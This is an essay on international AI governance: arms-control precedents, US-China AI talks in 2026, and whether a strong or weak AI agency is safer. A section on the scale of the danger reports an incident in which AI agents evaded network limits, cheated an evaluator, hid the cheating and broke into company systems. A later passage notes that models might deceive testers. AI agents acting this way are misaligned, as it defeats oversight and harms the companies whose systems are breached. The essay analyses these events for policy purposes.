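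| **START I (1991) and New START (2010)** | Numbers of long-range nuclear weapons | More than a thousand warheads each | American and Russian inspectors | Expired in 2009 and 2026 |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention (1993)** | All chemical weapons | Nuclear and conventional weapons | An international inspectorate | In force, with 193 members |

The START treaties seem to be counterexamples, because they limited nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. Emery-Xu and colleagues reply that both countries could already retaliate after any attack, so an extra warhead was worth little. The treaties also limited how many weapons each side deployed but left both free to design new ones.

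For AI, the question is therefore whether more capable models bring diminishing returns. If each new model gives its owner a bigger military advantage than the last, two rivals have no level at which they can comfortably stop. But developers might learn to build a class of AI systems that reliably do what their makers want. Emery-Xu and colleagues think states would then have little reason to build anything outside that class for a modest gain in ability, so a ban on dangerous AI would be acceptable to them with safe AI as a substitute.

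The missile treaties are encouraging evidence that rivals will tolerate a lot of inspection. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived for years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. The Americans could X-ray missile containers leaving Votkinsk to check that they held permitted missiles rather than banned ones. Resident inspectors at a chip factory would do a fairly similar job. Under New START, the United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections of each other's bases.

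But these treaties involved no third-party agency. As Wasil and colleagues describe, American and Russian officials inspected each other's sites, and a joint commission settled disputes by consensus. The treaties are therefore better precedents for a bilateral deal between the United States and China than for any of the four models.

New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, shows how consent can end. Inspections paused in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022. In February 2023 it suspended its participation, giving Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but neither could check the other as before. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, so it expired in February 2026. By then nobody had carried out an inspection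 for nearly six years. An AI agreement could similarly fail because of a crisis over Taiwan, even if neither side had cheated.

### An inspectorate that enters great powers' factories

The best precedent for a third-party agency is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors watched Russia and the United States destroy their declared chemical weapons, a process Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. They also visit ordinary chemical plants owned by private companies. The OPCW can start a surprise inspection within 12 hours of giving notice, and the host country may not refuse.

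When the United States joined the convention, it passed a law that lets the president refuse a surprise inspection that might threaten national security and forbids sending inspectors' samples abroad for analysis. Congress would probably demand similar exceptions from an AI agency. Exceptions like these would do little harm at a pesticide factory, but one for military data centres could cover the projects that China most wanted to inspect.

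American chemical companies might have opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they supported it, partly because members must restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. Their trade association estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States didn't join. An AI treaty that closed members' markets to non-members might win AI companies' support in the same way.

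The OPCW has also gained power despite Russia's objections. In 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let it say who was responsible for a chemical attack. That was possible because no member has a veto. It would be much harder today to get Russia, China or the United States to join an AI agency in which they had no veto.

Chemical weapons still fit the substitute thesis, because countries that gave them up kept bombs and missiles that were usually more effective. So the OPCW shows that great powers will let international inspectors into their factories, but not that they would do so for a technology they consider decisive.

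### Rules that mainly restrict other people

Great powers agree most readily to arrangements that keep a technology from other countries. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. They don't need the consent of the countries they refuse to supply, and all they have to give up themselves is some sales.

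Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that non-proliferation is easier than limiting the great powers, partly because customs officers can track goods that cross a border without seeing what happens inside a country. Cheating is also less dangerous, because the tenth state to acquire nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first. They consider non-proliferation, combined with norms for how the few owners use the technology, the only international option with a strong precedent.

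For AI, this would mean the United States and China keeping their frontier systems and cooperating to deny them to others. It would reduce the danger from terrorists and reckless smaller states, but the two would still race each other. Export controls also need constant attention. The Western allies' strict Cold War system gave way to the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement after the Soviet threat ended. Wassenaar, which does not include China, decides by consensus, and its critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the control lists.

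### How much the record can prove

Wasil and colleagues studied the IAEA, the START treaties, the OPCW, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Biological Weapons Convention because each deals with a dual-use technology, as an AI agreement would. They described each one's purpose, powers and governance, and one dispute over compliance.

That choice makes the study useful for designing an agreement but much less useful for predicting whether anyone would sign it. All five arrangements came into existence, so the study cannot show how often states refuse, and it covers only one dispute per agreement, which is too few to show how often members cheat. Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, pointing to the inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW and the lack of them under the Biological Weapons Convention. This contrast is some evidence for their conclusion, but states may simply allow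 more inspection where they have less to hide.

The substitute thesis has two weaknesses. Nearly every weapon has some sort of substitute, so a sceptic can explain away any successful treaty after the fact. The thesis has also had few real tests. Governments discussed abolishing submarines in 1921–22, bombers in 1932–34, atomic weapons in 1946 and ballistic missiles at Reykjavík in 1986, and failed each time. Even if one attempt in four succeeded on average, four failures in a row would happen about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32).

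The failure at Reykjavík is the most worrying for AI because a promising line of research was harder to give up than weapons that both sides already had. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to a deal, but Gorbachev wanted to confine American work on missile defence to the laboratory, and Reagan refused.

AI also differs from most weapons in that it might escape its owner's control, which could make the major powers more willing to restrict it. If governments came to believe that an advanced system would probably escape, they would see it more as British analysts saw germ weapons, which could harm the side that used them. So the thesis is good evidence that the major powers will not restrict AI they regard as a controllable advantage, but much weaker evidence about how they would treat AI they fear.

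### What Trump and Xi have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The first AI talks under Donald Trump followed from a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

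Those talks took place in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called them the two countries' first AI dialogue under that arrangement (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue, while the White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

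The dialogue had therefore met once before it was named. It is less clear whether the November round took place. The caption on a Caixin column by Gilad Abiri, published on 24 November, still described the round as due that month, and neither government seems to have announced since that it happened.

The US and China appear to want overlapping things from their AI dialogue. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In October, after speaking to someone involved on the Chinese side, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested three topics in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: defining what counts as a major risk, settling the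 rules for reporting incidents, and bringing more countries into the discussion. The article went further than Bessent on incidents and called for deadlines and some consequence for a government that fails to report.

The details of an alert channel matter because telling a rival that you have lost control of a model is embarrassing and might reveal what the model can do. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements leave open who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. A channel also needs someone to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

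Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Xinhua's account doesn't mention this agreement, so it would be wise to wait for a joint text before relying on it.

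Even if both governments meant it, the promise would not limit what either may develop. A government could train any model it liked and still comply by keeping an officer in the room. Outsiders would also find it very hard to check whether the officer had made the decision or merely approved it. This fits the substitute thesis well, since each side gives up only what a human's approval can replace.

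Trump has been much less willing to accept international rules. At the same meeting of Pacific leaders, he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September he had said that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). His administration already opposed international rules in September 2025, when the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. But that same week Trump promised an AI system to help verify the Biological Weapons Convention, so the administration does not object to verification in principle.

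Competition over chips continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the US lead in technology was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations.

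The US-China dialogue does have practical value. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' view that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China presumably learns something too, which may be why both governments keep taking part. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough at the September summit, though analysts it quoted valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from growing. For now, the two governments are exploring the beginnings of a bilateral standards agreement, without an agency.

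### Russia, the UN and the companies

Russia is unlikely to be an early member of a strong agency, even though it is well behind in frontier AI and so might be expected to favour limits on the leaders. It has suspended New START, and in December 2024 it was one of only three countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 supported. An agreement on frontier training could start without Russia, as long as the agency did not depend on the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

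The UN's secretary-general can propose an agency but cannot make anyone join. The permanent members can veto candidates for the post, so candidates have good reason not to alarm them. Even so, one candidate openly asked for AI rules like those on nuclear weapons. Headlines have presented Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head and Argentina's nominee for the job, as opposing global control of AI. He could hold that view and still support inspections, because the IAEA inspects nuclear plants without controlling them.

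Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for restraint in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A company that wants a slower pace faces the same prisoner's dilemma as the states, because it loses customers and researchers if it slows down alone. It therefore has a reason to support rules that also bind its rivals, including Chinese companies that American law cannot reach.

Companies may be easier to bind than governments. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states often break treaties, whereas even a country with little AI can impose a billion-dollar fine on Google. This advantage depends on private companies leading AI development. A government that came to see frontier AI as vital to its defence might take over development, and the agency would then have to inspect a state instead of a company.

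### What each side would give up

The bargain looks different to each party, and it gets more demanding with each model.

| Model | United States | China | Other states | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standards** | Gives up some freedom over its own rules; gains easier access to foreign markets | Gives up little; gains a say in rules that others might write without it | Give up little; gain expert rules they could not write alone | Give up some choice of tests; gain one set of rules for many markets |
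| **Verification** | Opens its data centres; gains reliable knowledge of Chinese projects | Opens its data centres and risks a chip cutoff; gains reliable knowledge of American projects | Accept inspection of any large clusters; gain some protection from a race they cannot win | Lose some secrecy; gain assurance about their rivals |
| **Enforcement** | Lets an outside body stop American training runs; gains a way to stop Chinese ones in time | Lets an outside body stop Chinese training runs; gains a way to stop American ones in time | Accept orders over which they may have little say; gain faster protection | Risk losing a run halfway through; gain protection from reckless rivals |
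| **Control** | Gives up its lead; gains an end to the race | Gives up its chance of overtaking; gains a share in the most advanced AI | Give up hopes of their own frontier AI; gain a share of the benefits | Lose their most valuable business; gain compensation or contracts |

The state leading the AI race has the weakest reason to sign. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that states prefer to limit a race while they are unsure who will win, and lose interest as they become confident of winning. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a state, losing is worth −100, and a treaty that stops the race is worth 10 to each side. If each has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 0 on average, so both sign. If the United States thinks it has a 70% chance, racing is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 to it on average, so it refuses.

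Even a small perceived risk of catastrophe would change the answer. If the race also had a 3% chance of ending in a disaster with a payoff of −1,000 for each side, racing would be worth 0.97 × 40 − 0.03 × 1,000, or about 9, and the United States would sign. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two officials with the same view of China could reach opposite conclusions about a treaty because they estimate the risk of disaster differently. Bessent's remarks about keeping the lead make sense for someone who puts that risk near zero.

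The weaker side could also offer the leader better terms. The Washington Naval Treaty openly allowed Japan only three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. An AI treaty could likewise let the United States keep more computing power than China. Japan came to resent its share and left the treaty, so a ratio that gets a treaty signed may also cause it to end sooner.

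### Inducements to join

Chips are the most obvious thing the United States could offer China. In November 2026, Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence. Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own, so the H200 would be a poor inducement. Better chips would be more attractive, but they would also help a rival catch up. The United States could reduce that risk by supplying them only with sealed monitoring devices and only to declared data centres, which would also make inspection easier. Such an offer will become less attractive as Chinese chips improve, but Bessent thinks they are many years behind. If he is right, the United States has some time to make the offer.

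Other countries mostly want access, which Emery-Xu and colleagues would provide over the internet. They cite Stafford and Trager (2022), who found that a formal guarantee to share benefits can persuade some weaker states to drop out of a race. The IAEA and OPCW already do something like this by helping members with peaceful nuclear energy and chemistry. Wasil and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI.

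The value of a promise of access depends on whether members believe it. To guard against a cutoff, members could bind several independent suppliers to the same promise, or the treaty could require at least a year's notice before anyone withdrew the service. Many countries want their own chips and would see access over the internet as second best. They could turn instead to China's new Shanghai-based organisation, which offers help in building AI capacity.

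A state that fears attack needs protection as well as money and access. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute much of the success of nuclear non-proliferation to the great powers, which protected states that complied and threatened those that did not. A middle power might give up its own military AI if the United States promised to defend it against other states' military AI. No one can offer the United States or China such a guarantee, so each would have to rely on the other's restraint.

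Seats and votes are easier to offer than other inducements. The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 places on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology and fills the other 22 by election. An AI agency could reserve seats for the countries with the most computing power. Companies might accept inspection more readily if it replaced several national audits.

### Signs that consent is growing or shrinking

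Friendly statements are weak evidence that a government would accept inspection, because one that intends to refuse can make them too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a government would accept inspectors. If 90% of willing governments and 80% of unwilling ones would call for human control of AI, such a call raises that estimate only to about 11%. Opening a data centre to foreign inspectors for a trial is much stronger evidence. If half of willing governments and only 5% of unwilling ones would do that, it raises the estimate from 10% to about 53%.

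The dialogue would be making modest early progress if it met on schedule, included engineers as well as trade officials, and produced a shared definition of a serious incident. A real alert would be stronger evidence, particularly if the government that sent it had to admit something embarrassing and the other side did not exploit it. If one country had a serious incident and the other learned of it from the newspapers, that would suggest that the channel is largely unused in practice.

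A joint test of the same AI model by American and Chinese specialists would be a stronger sign of acceptance than another summit statement. So would an invitation to inspect one civilian data centre in each country, or a chip sale that depended on monitoring. These steps would mean more because both governments would have to give up some secrecy. For the stronger agency models, the sign would be a law that makes an outside body's orders binding in the United States or China. A verification agency could start work without such a law.

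The United States and China would be growing less willing to accept an agency if their dialogue lapsed, if either government moved its leading AI projects into secret military sites, or if a dispute over chips or Taiwan ended the talks, as the conflict over Ukraine helped to end inspections under New START. Falling Chinese demand for American chips is a less obvious warning sign, because it leaves the United States with less to offer or threaten to withhold.

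Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Setting a date for the next round of AI talks and naming officials to answer the incident channel would be small steps that outsiders could check.

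## Is a strong agency more dangerous than a weak one?

Governments may have reasons besides protecting their sovereignty to refuse an agency real power. An agency that could stop AI projects anywhere might abuse that power, fall under one country's control or make a terrible mistake, but one that couldn't stop them might be unable to prevent a catastrophe. Which risk to accept depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is.

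### How serious is the danger?

Some of the best evidence comes from an accident. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in cybersecurity. The agents got around limits on their network access, exchanged messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

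The UN panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. Researchers had long expected this to require an AI system with an unintended goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic security. It was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide it, because such agents might also learn to plan around better safeguards.

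The panel did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. According to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), its preliminary report had found no guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, which is a much weaker claim than that catastrophe is likely. The brief also notes that AI failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. This is a good argument for an international body that collects incident reports, but a weaker one for a body that can halt training, since people stopped these agents without such a body.

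Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had built them to do. They say that if a developer sets a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforces any rules, harmful shortcuts become the logical route. They also object to reading motives into the text agents produce. In their view, companies' liability for misconduct is reason enough to act, and no contested theory of catastrophe is needed.

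Liability works well for a breach like this one, because the victim can sue. It works less well as the possible damage grows, because a company can't pay more than it is worth, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no court to hear the case. If a company worth $1 trillion risks doing $20 trillion of damage, it bears at most a twentieth of the cost.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, also hold the companies responsible but agree that new technical and policy measures are urgent. They would address specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, instead of assuming that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They are cautiously optimistic that, with enough investment, methods of controlling agents can keep up with what agents can do. They find it encouraging that the agents' behaviour became public while the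 agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm.

But Kapoor and Narayanan also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. This supports giving inspectors access to laboratories, because rules that apply only when a company releases a model would miss an accident during testing. The incident is a strong reason to inspect AI development, but nobody can tell from it whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.2% or 20%.

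### How a strong agency could go wrong

Concentrated power does not always lead to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts disaster needs to explain how that power becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it fail. The paper adds that spreading powerful AI widely is not automatically safe.

One bloc could control the agency from the start. Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project with a monopoly on frontier training, in which the United States would have 52% of the votes. Eight other founding members, including the United Kingdom, Japan and the Netherlands, would share 15%. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought chose this design because it expects the plan to be more feasible and less bureaucratic if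 other countries have a say in only a few decisions. China could join, but not as a founder, and would probably see the project as an American monopoly with some foreign investors.

Companies could capture an agency too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one participant warned that established firms could use compute chokepoints and influence over standards to squeeze new laboratories. An agency that licensed large training runs would give them an opportunity to do this. A $100 million safety test would be a small expense for the largest developers but could bankrupt a new one, so they might lobby for expensive tests even if the tests didn't improve safety.

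Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how an agency with a monopoly on development could become more powerful than the governments that created it. The project's board would decide whose instructions its AI obeys. If that AI then improved itself very quickly, the project might soon be able to automate most of the economy, build an army and sabotage any rival. Other governments would have a say only if the project chose to give them one.

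Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that an international monopoly might lack the physical means to dominate anyone, much as a scientific agency with a nuclear warhead would have no missile to deliver it. The comparison is not very reassuring, because an AI system can attack computer networks without a missile. But factories and armies take time to build, and other governments might notice them being built. Forethought thinks those governments could restrain a single country's project by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment. They would find it harder to restrain a group of countries that included the whole chip supply chain. So although adding members makes it harder for one government to abuse the project, it also makes the project harder for outsiders to stop.

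A single developer would also be an obvious target for theft. If five companies each have a 10% chance of losing a frontier model to thieves in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 41%. An agency with a 30% chance would still be less likely to have a model stolen. But if the agency were far ahead of everyone else, only it could match the stolen model, whereas four other companies could match a model stolen from one of five similar companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a project under the US government's direct control, warns that a project with too little caution or security could damage national security more than having no central project.

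If there is only one laboratory, no rival can catch its mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues, who proposed the consortium with a worldwide monopoly, acknowledge that research groups with varied approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest fewer than ten coordinated laboratories with independent scientific direction as an alternative, although this would make security and control harder. The Hugging Face breach shows how outsiders can help, because the UN panel was able to use disclosures from two separate companies and an investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group. If one agency had run the tests, owned all the damaged systems and investigated itself, outsiders would have depended on what it chose to publish.

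Lastly, restrictions can outlast the reason for them. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions on Iraq in 1990 with no expiry date. Lifting them required a new resolution, which the United States or the United Kingdom could veto. The sanctions lasted until 2003 and contributed to severe hardship among ordinary Iraqis. A limit on AI training could remain in place after researchers had learned to train larger models safely, because some members benefited from holding the others back. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that institutions often reflect the balance of power when they were created, so states that become stronger later have growing reason to challenge those institutions.

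### Would the protections work?

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns that too much centralisation can create single points of failure, and points to constitutions that divide authority to prevent tyranny. An AI agency could similarly have separate bodies to set limits, inspect sites and develop models. This would help with the problem of self-investigation, since inspectors would not be judging their own laboratory, but it would do little to prevent capture if the same country had a majority in all three bodies.

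A technical version would require several governments to each supply a digital key before a large training run could start. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States and China would be more willing to give each other a key to a third party's computers than to their own. The keys could stop the agency from secretly training a more powerful model, but not from misusing one it had already trained.

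For major decisions, such as releasing model weights or changing the AI's basic goals, Forethought would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The United States and the other founders would together have 67% of the votes, just enough to meet the voting requirement without anyone else. Outsiders could buy another 23% of the shares, but companies that did so could not vote. If companies bought all of those shares and the count excluded them, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could meet the voting requirement alone.

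Agreement among the founders is a better check. Six of the nine would have to agree, so any four of the other eight could block the United States. However, most of those countries depend on the United States for their defence and might hesitate to block it. They also couldn't pass anything without American votes.

Forethought would spread the data centres across the founding countries, with half of them in the United States. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them without six of the nine parts. This would protect a stored copy well. But a model has to be in usable form on a data centre's chips to answer questions, and a government that seized the building might be able to extract it.

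The founders would therefore all have kill switches, mainly in case the United States took over the data centres. If a switch works by sending a stop signal, the government that seizes the building can cut the cable first. Chips that need regular permission to keep running, as in Aguirre's plan, would be safer. But if every founder had to give permission, any of the nine governments could shut down a service that all of them might depend on. If each had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, by mistake or during a dispute, the chance of a shutdown that year would be about 9%.

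Forethought would also make the arrangement temporary. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. This follows the example of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began under interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them with permanent ones in 1973. But the United States could not have used Intelsat's satellites to overpower the other members during the negotiations. If an AGI project could gain a decisive advantage as quickly as Forethought fears, five years might be far too long to wait.

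Expiry dates seem more useful for restrictions. A compute limit could lapse every two years unless members voted to renew it, which would avoid the problem with the Iraq sanctions. A simple majority is probably the best rule for renewal, because a two-thirds rule would let a minority end a limit that the world still needed.

All these protections also make an agency slower. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) write that a central institution has advantages such as political power and efficiency, but risks becoming slow and brittle. An agency that needed six governments' agreement to respond to an escaped AI system might be safe from capture but too slow to do its main job.

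### Comparing the two errors

A strong agency is better than a weak one if

*r* × *C* > *a* × *A* + *B*

where *r* is how much it reduces the chance of catastrophe, *C* is the harm a catastrophe would do, *a* is how much it adds to the chance of serious abuse, *A* is the harm from that abuse, and *B* is the value of the benefits people would have to forgo.

Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and serious abuse would do 600. The strong agency cuts the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 3%, raises the chance of abuse by 1 percentage point, and causes 8 units of harm through delayed medicines and other lost benefits. It prevents 20 units of expected harm and causes 14, so it is better than the weak agency by 6 units. All these numbers are invented, and the table shows what happens when one of them changes.

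| What changes | Catastrophe avoided (*r* × *C*) | Abuse added (*a* × *A*) | Benefits forgone (*B*) | Advantage of the strong agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 20 | 6 | 8 | +6 |
| **It reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 1 point** | 10 | 6 | 8 | −4 |
| **It reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 0.2 points** | 2 | 6 | 8 | −12 |
| **It adds 3 points to the chance of abuse** | 20 | 18 | 8 | −6 |
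| **Abuse is as harmful as catastrophe** | 20 | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| **The benefits forgone are worth 20** | 20 | 6 | 20 | −6 |
| **It lowers the chance of abuse by 1 point** | 20 | −6 | 8 | +18 |

With the other numbers fixed, the weak agency becomes the better choice if the strong one reduces the chance of catastrophe by less than 1.4 points, raises the chance of abuse by more than 2 points, or reduces benefits by more than 14 units. The harm from abuse would change the answer only if it exceeded 1,200 units, which is more than the harm from a catastrophe. So in this example, two people can disagree considerably about how bad a world dictatorship would be and still reach the same conclusion.

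People may think *r* is small for two very different reasons. Some may think a catastrophe was never likely. Others may think it is quite likely but doubt that the agency could find hidden data centres. Better detection would persuade only some of the second group.

In the last row, the strong agency makes abuse less likely. That could be true if the alternative is a race that leaves one government or company in charge. Forethought thinks an international project would carry less risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship than a US-only project, but more risk of concentrated power than well-regulated private development. Critics who worry about an agency's power therefore need to say who would have that power without it.

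The inputs can also affect each other. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative drives people to unsupervised tools and foreign providers. It cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Under harsh restrictions, people could therefore forgo more benefits, and the agency could prevent less harm because it would see less of what people were doing. If *r* fell to 1.5 points and the benefits forgone rose to 12, the strong agency's advantage of 6 would become a disadvantage of 3.

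Poorer countries would bear much of this burden. According to the paper, the United States has about three quarters of the computing performance in the world's AI clusters and China has about 15%. Most other countries cannot train frontier models, so they often depend on models they can download and adapt. A strong agency that restricted those models would need to offer a good substitute.

Refusing to act relies on a guess that *r* is small. It therefore doesn't avoid the problem sceptics may raise, that the calculation should not justify coercion because nobody knows *r*. Someone who thinks *r* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 5 points should use the average of 2.6, which favours the strong agency by 12. If the same person also thinks the agency is equally likely to add 0.5 or 6 points to the chance of abuse, the average is 3.25 and the strong agency is worse by 1.5. Uncertainty is a poor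 reason to leave either catastrophe or abuse out of the calculation.

### A treaty that restricts AI only if tests find danger

Governments can sign a treaty before settling these estimates. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a conditional treaty that would pause development only when a model posed an unacceptable risk.

National AI safety institutes would first choose a compute threshold. A developer training a model above that threshold would have to let public testers examine the model, including some of its inner workings, at intervals during development. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk of misuse or loss of control, the government would have to ensure that development paused. Unlike MAGIC, the treaty would give no exemption to an international laboratory. It would ideally cover military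 models too, and would need to include the United States and China.

Governments that disagree about the danger might sign the same condition because they expect different results from it. A government that considers catastrophe far-fetched expects its companies to pass the tests, so it thinks it is giving up little, while one that fears catastrophe gets a promise that dangerous projects will stop.

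This makes the treaty depend heavily on the tests. The UK's institute has said that current tests cannot certify that a system is safe. US nuclear regulators can set a target of less than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor's core, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier AI model. A model might also pass by deceiving its testers, a risk illustrated by the OpenAI agents that cheated an evaluator.

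The treaty's members would also have to decide what happens when test results are unclear. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes two approaches. Luca Righetti wants tests that could clearly persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide evidence that it is safe. After an unclear result, training could continue under the first approach but would have to stop under the second. With today's tests, this choice could matter more than the official risk threshold.

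National loyalties could also interfere. An institute may be able to carry out the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country. The American institute would then decide whether American companies had to pause, and China would have to trust its answer. The treaty could reduce this problem by letting foreign experts observe the tests, but governments would worry about secrets leaking.

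### Should the agency start weak?

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a timing problem called the Collingridge dilemma. Governments that regulate a technology early may write rules for the wrong risks, but if they wait until they understand it, people who are harder to regulate may already have it. Starting with a weak agency seems a reasonable compromise, because it can learn about the risks before it gets the power to make serious mistakes. More countries would probably join too. Cihon and colleagues note that a central institution has difficulty combining strict rules with wide participation.

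A framework convention is the usual legal way to do this. States first agree on general aims and a procedure, then add detailed obligations in later agreements called protocols. The results have varied. Countries adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and, only two years later, the Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-damaging chemicals. The UN climate convention dates from 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol, which limited emissions, did not take effect until 2005, and the United States never ratified it. The ozone-damaging chemicals had a few large producers and increasingly good substitutes, whereas fossil fuels powered most of the world economy. Frontier AI has few producers so far, but the economy's growing dependence on it makes the climate example worrying.

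Nuclear safeguards also grew stronger, but only over decades and after inspectors had missed Iraq's secret programme. An AI agency may not have that long. If it takes a catastrophe to persuade governments to strengthen the agency, the stronger powers will come too late to prevent that catastrophe.

A weak agency could make things worse by giving governments a false sense of safety. Suppose 10 of every 100 new frontier models are dangerous and the agency's test catches half of the dangerous ones. If developers still build 100 models, 5 dangerous ones get through instead of 10. But if governments feel safe enough to allow 200 models, 10 dangerous ones get through, as many as with 100 models and no test. The agency could limit this risk by publishing how often its tests miss known dangers, though its own members might not want it to.

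Governments could reduce both problems by agreeing on the strong powers now but leaving them inactive until a specific event, such as a failed test or an AI incident above an agreed severity. The powers should then take effect unless members vote to stop them, as UN sanctions did under the Iran deal. A pause that expired after, say, 60 days unless members voted to renew it would keep a false alarm from becoming a permanent ban. States would also be wise to agree early, before one country gets so far ahead that it loses interest in limits.

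The agency would still need some powers from the start, because it could not recruit inspectors, find existing chips and learn to check a data centre in the week after a serious incident. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports a recommendation that a framework convention specify at the outset its verification methods and a timetable for negotiating later protocols. Inspectors could then begin counting chips and visiting laboratories while governments still argued over who should be able to stop a training run.
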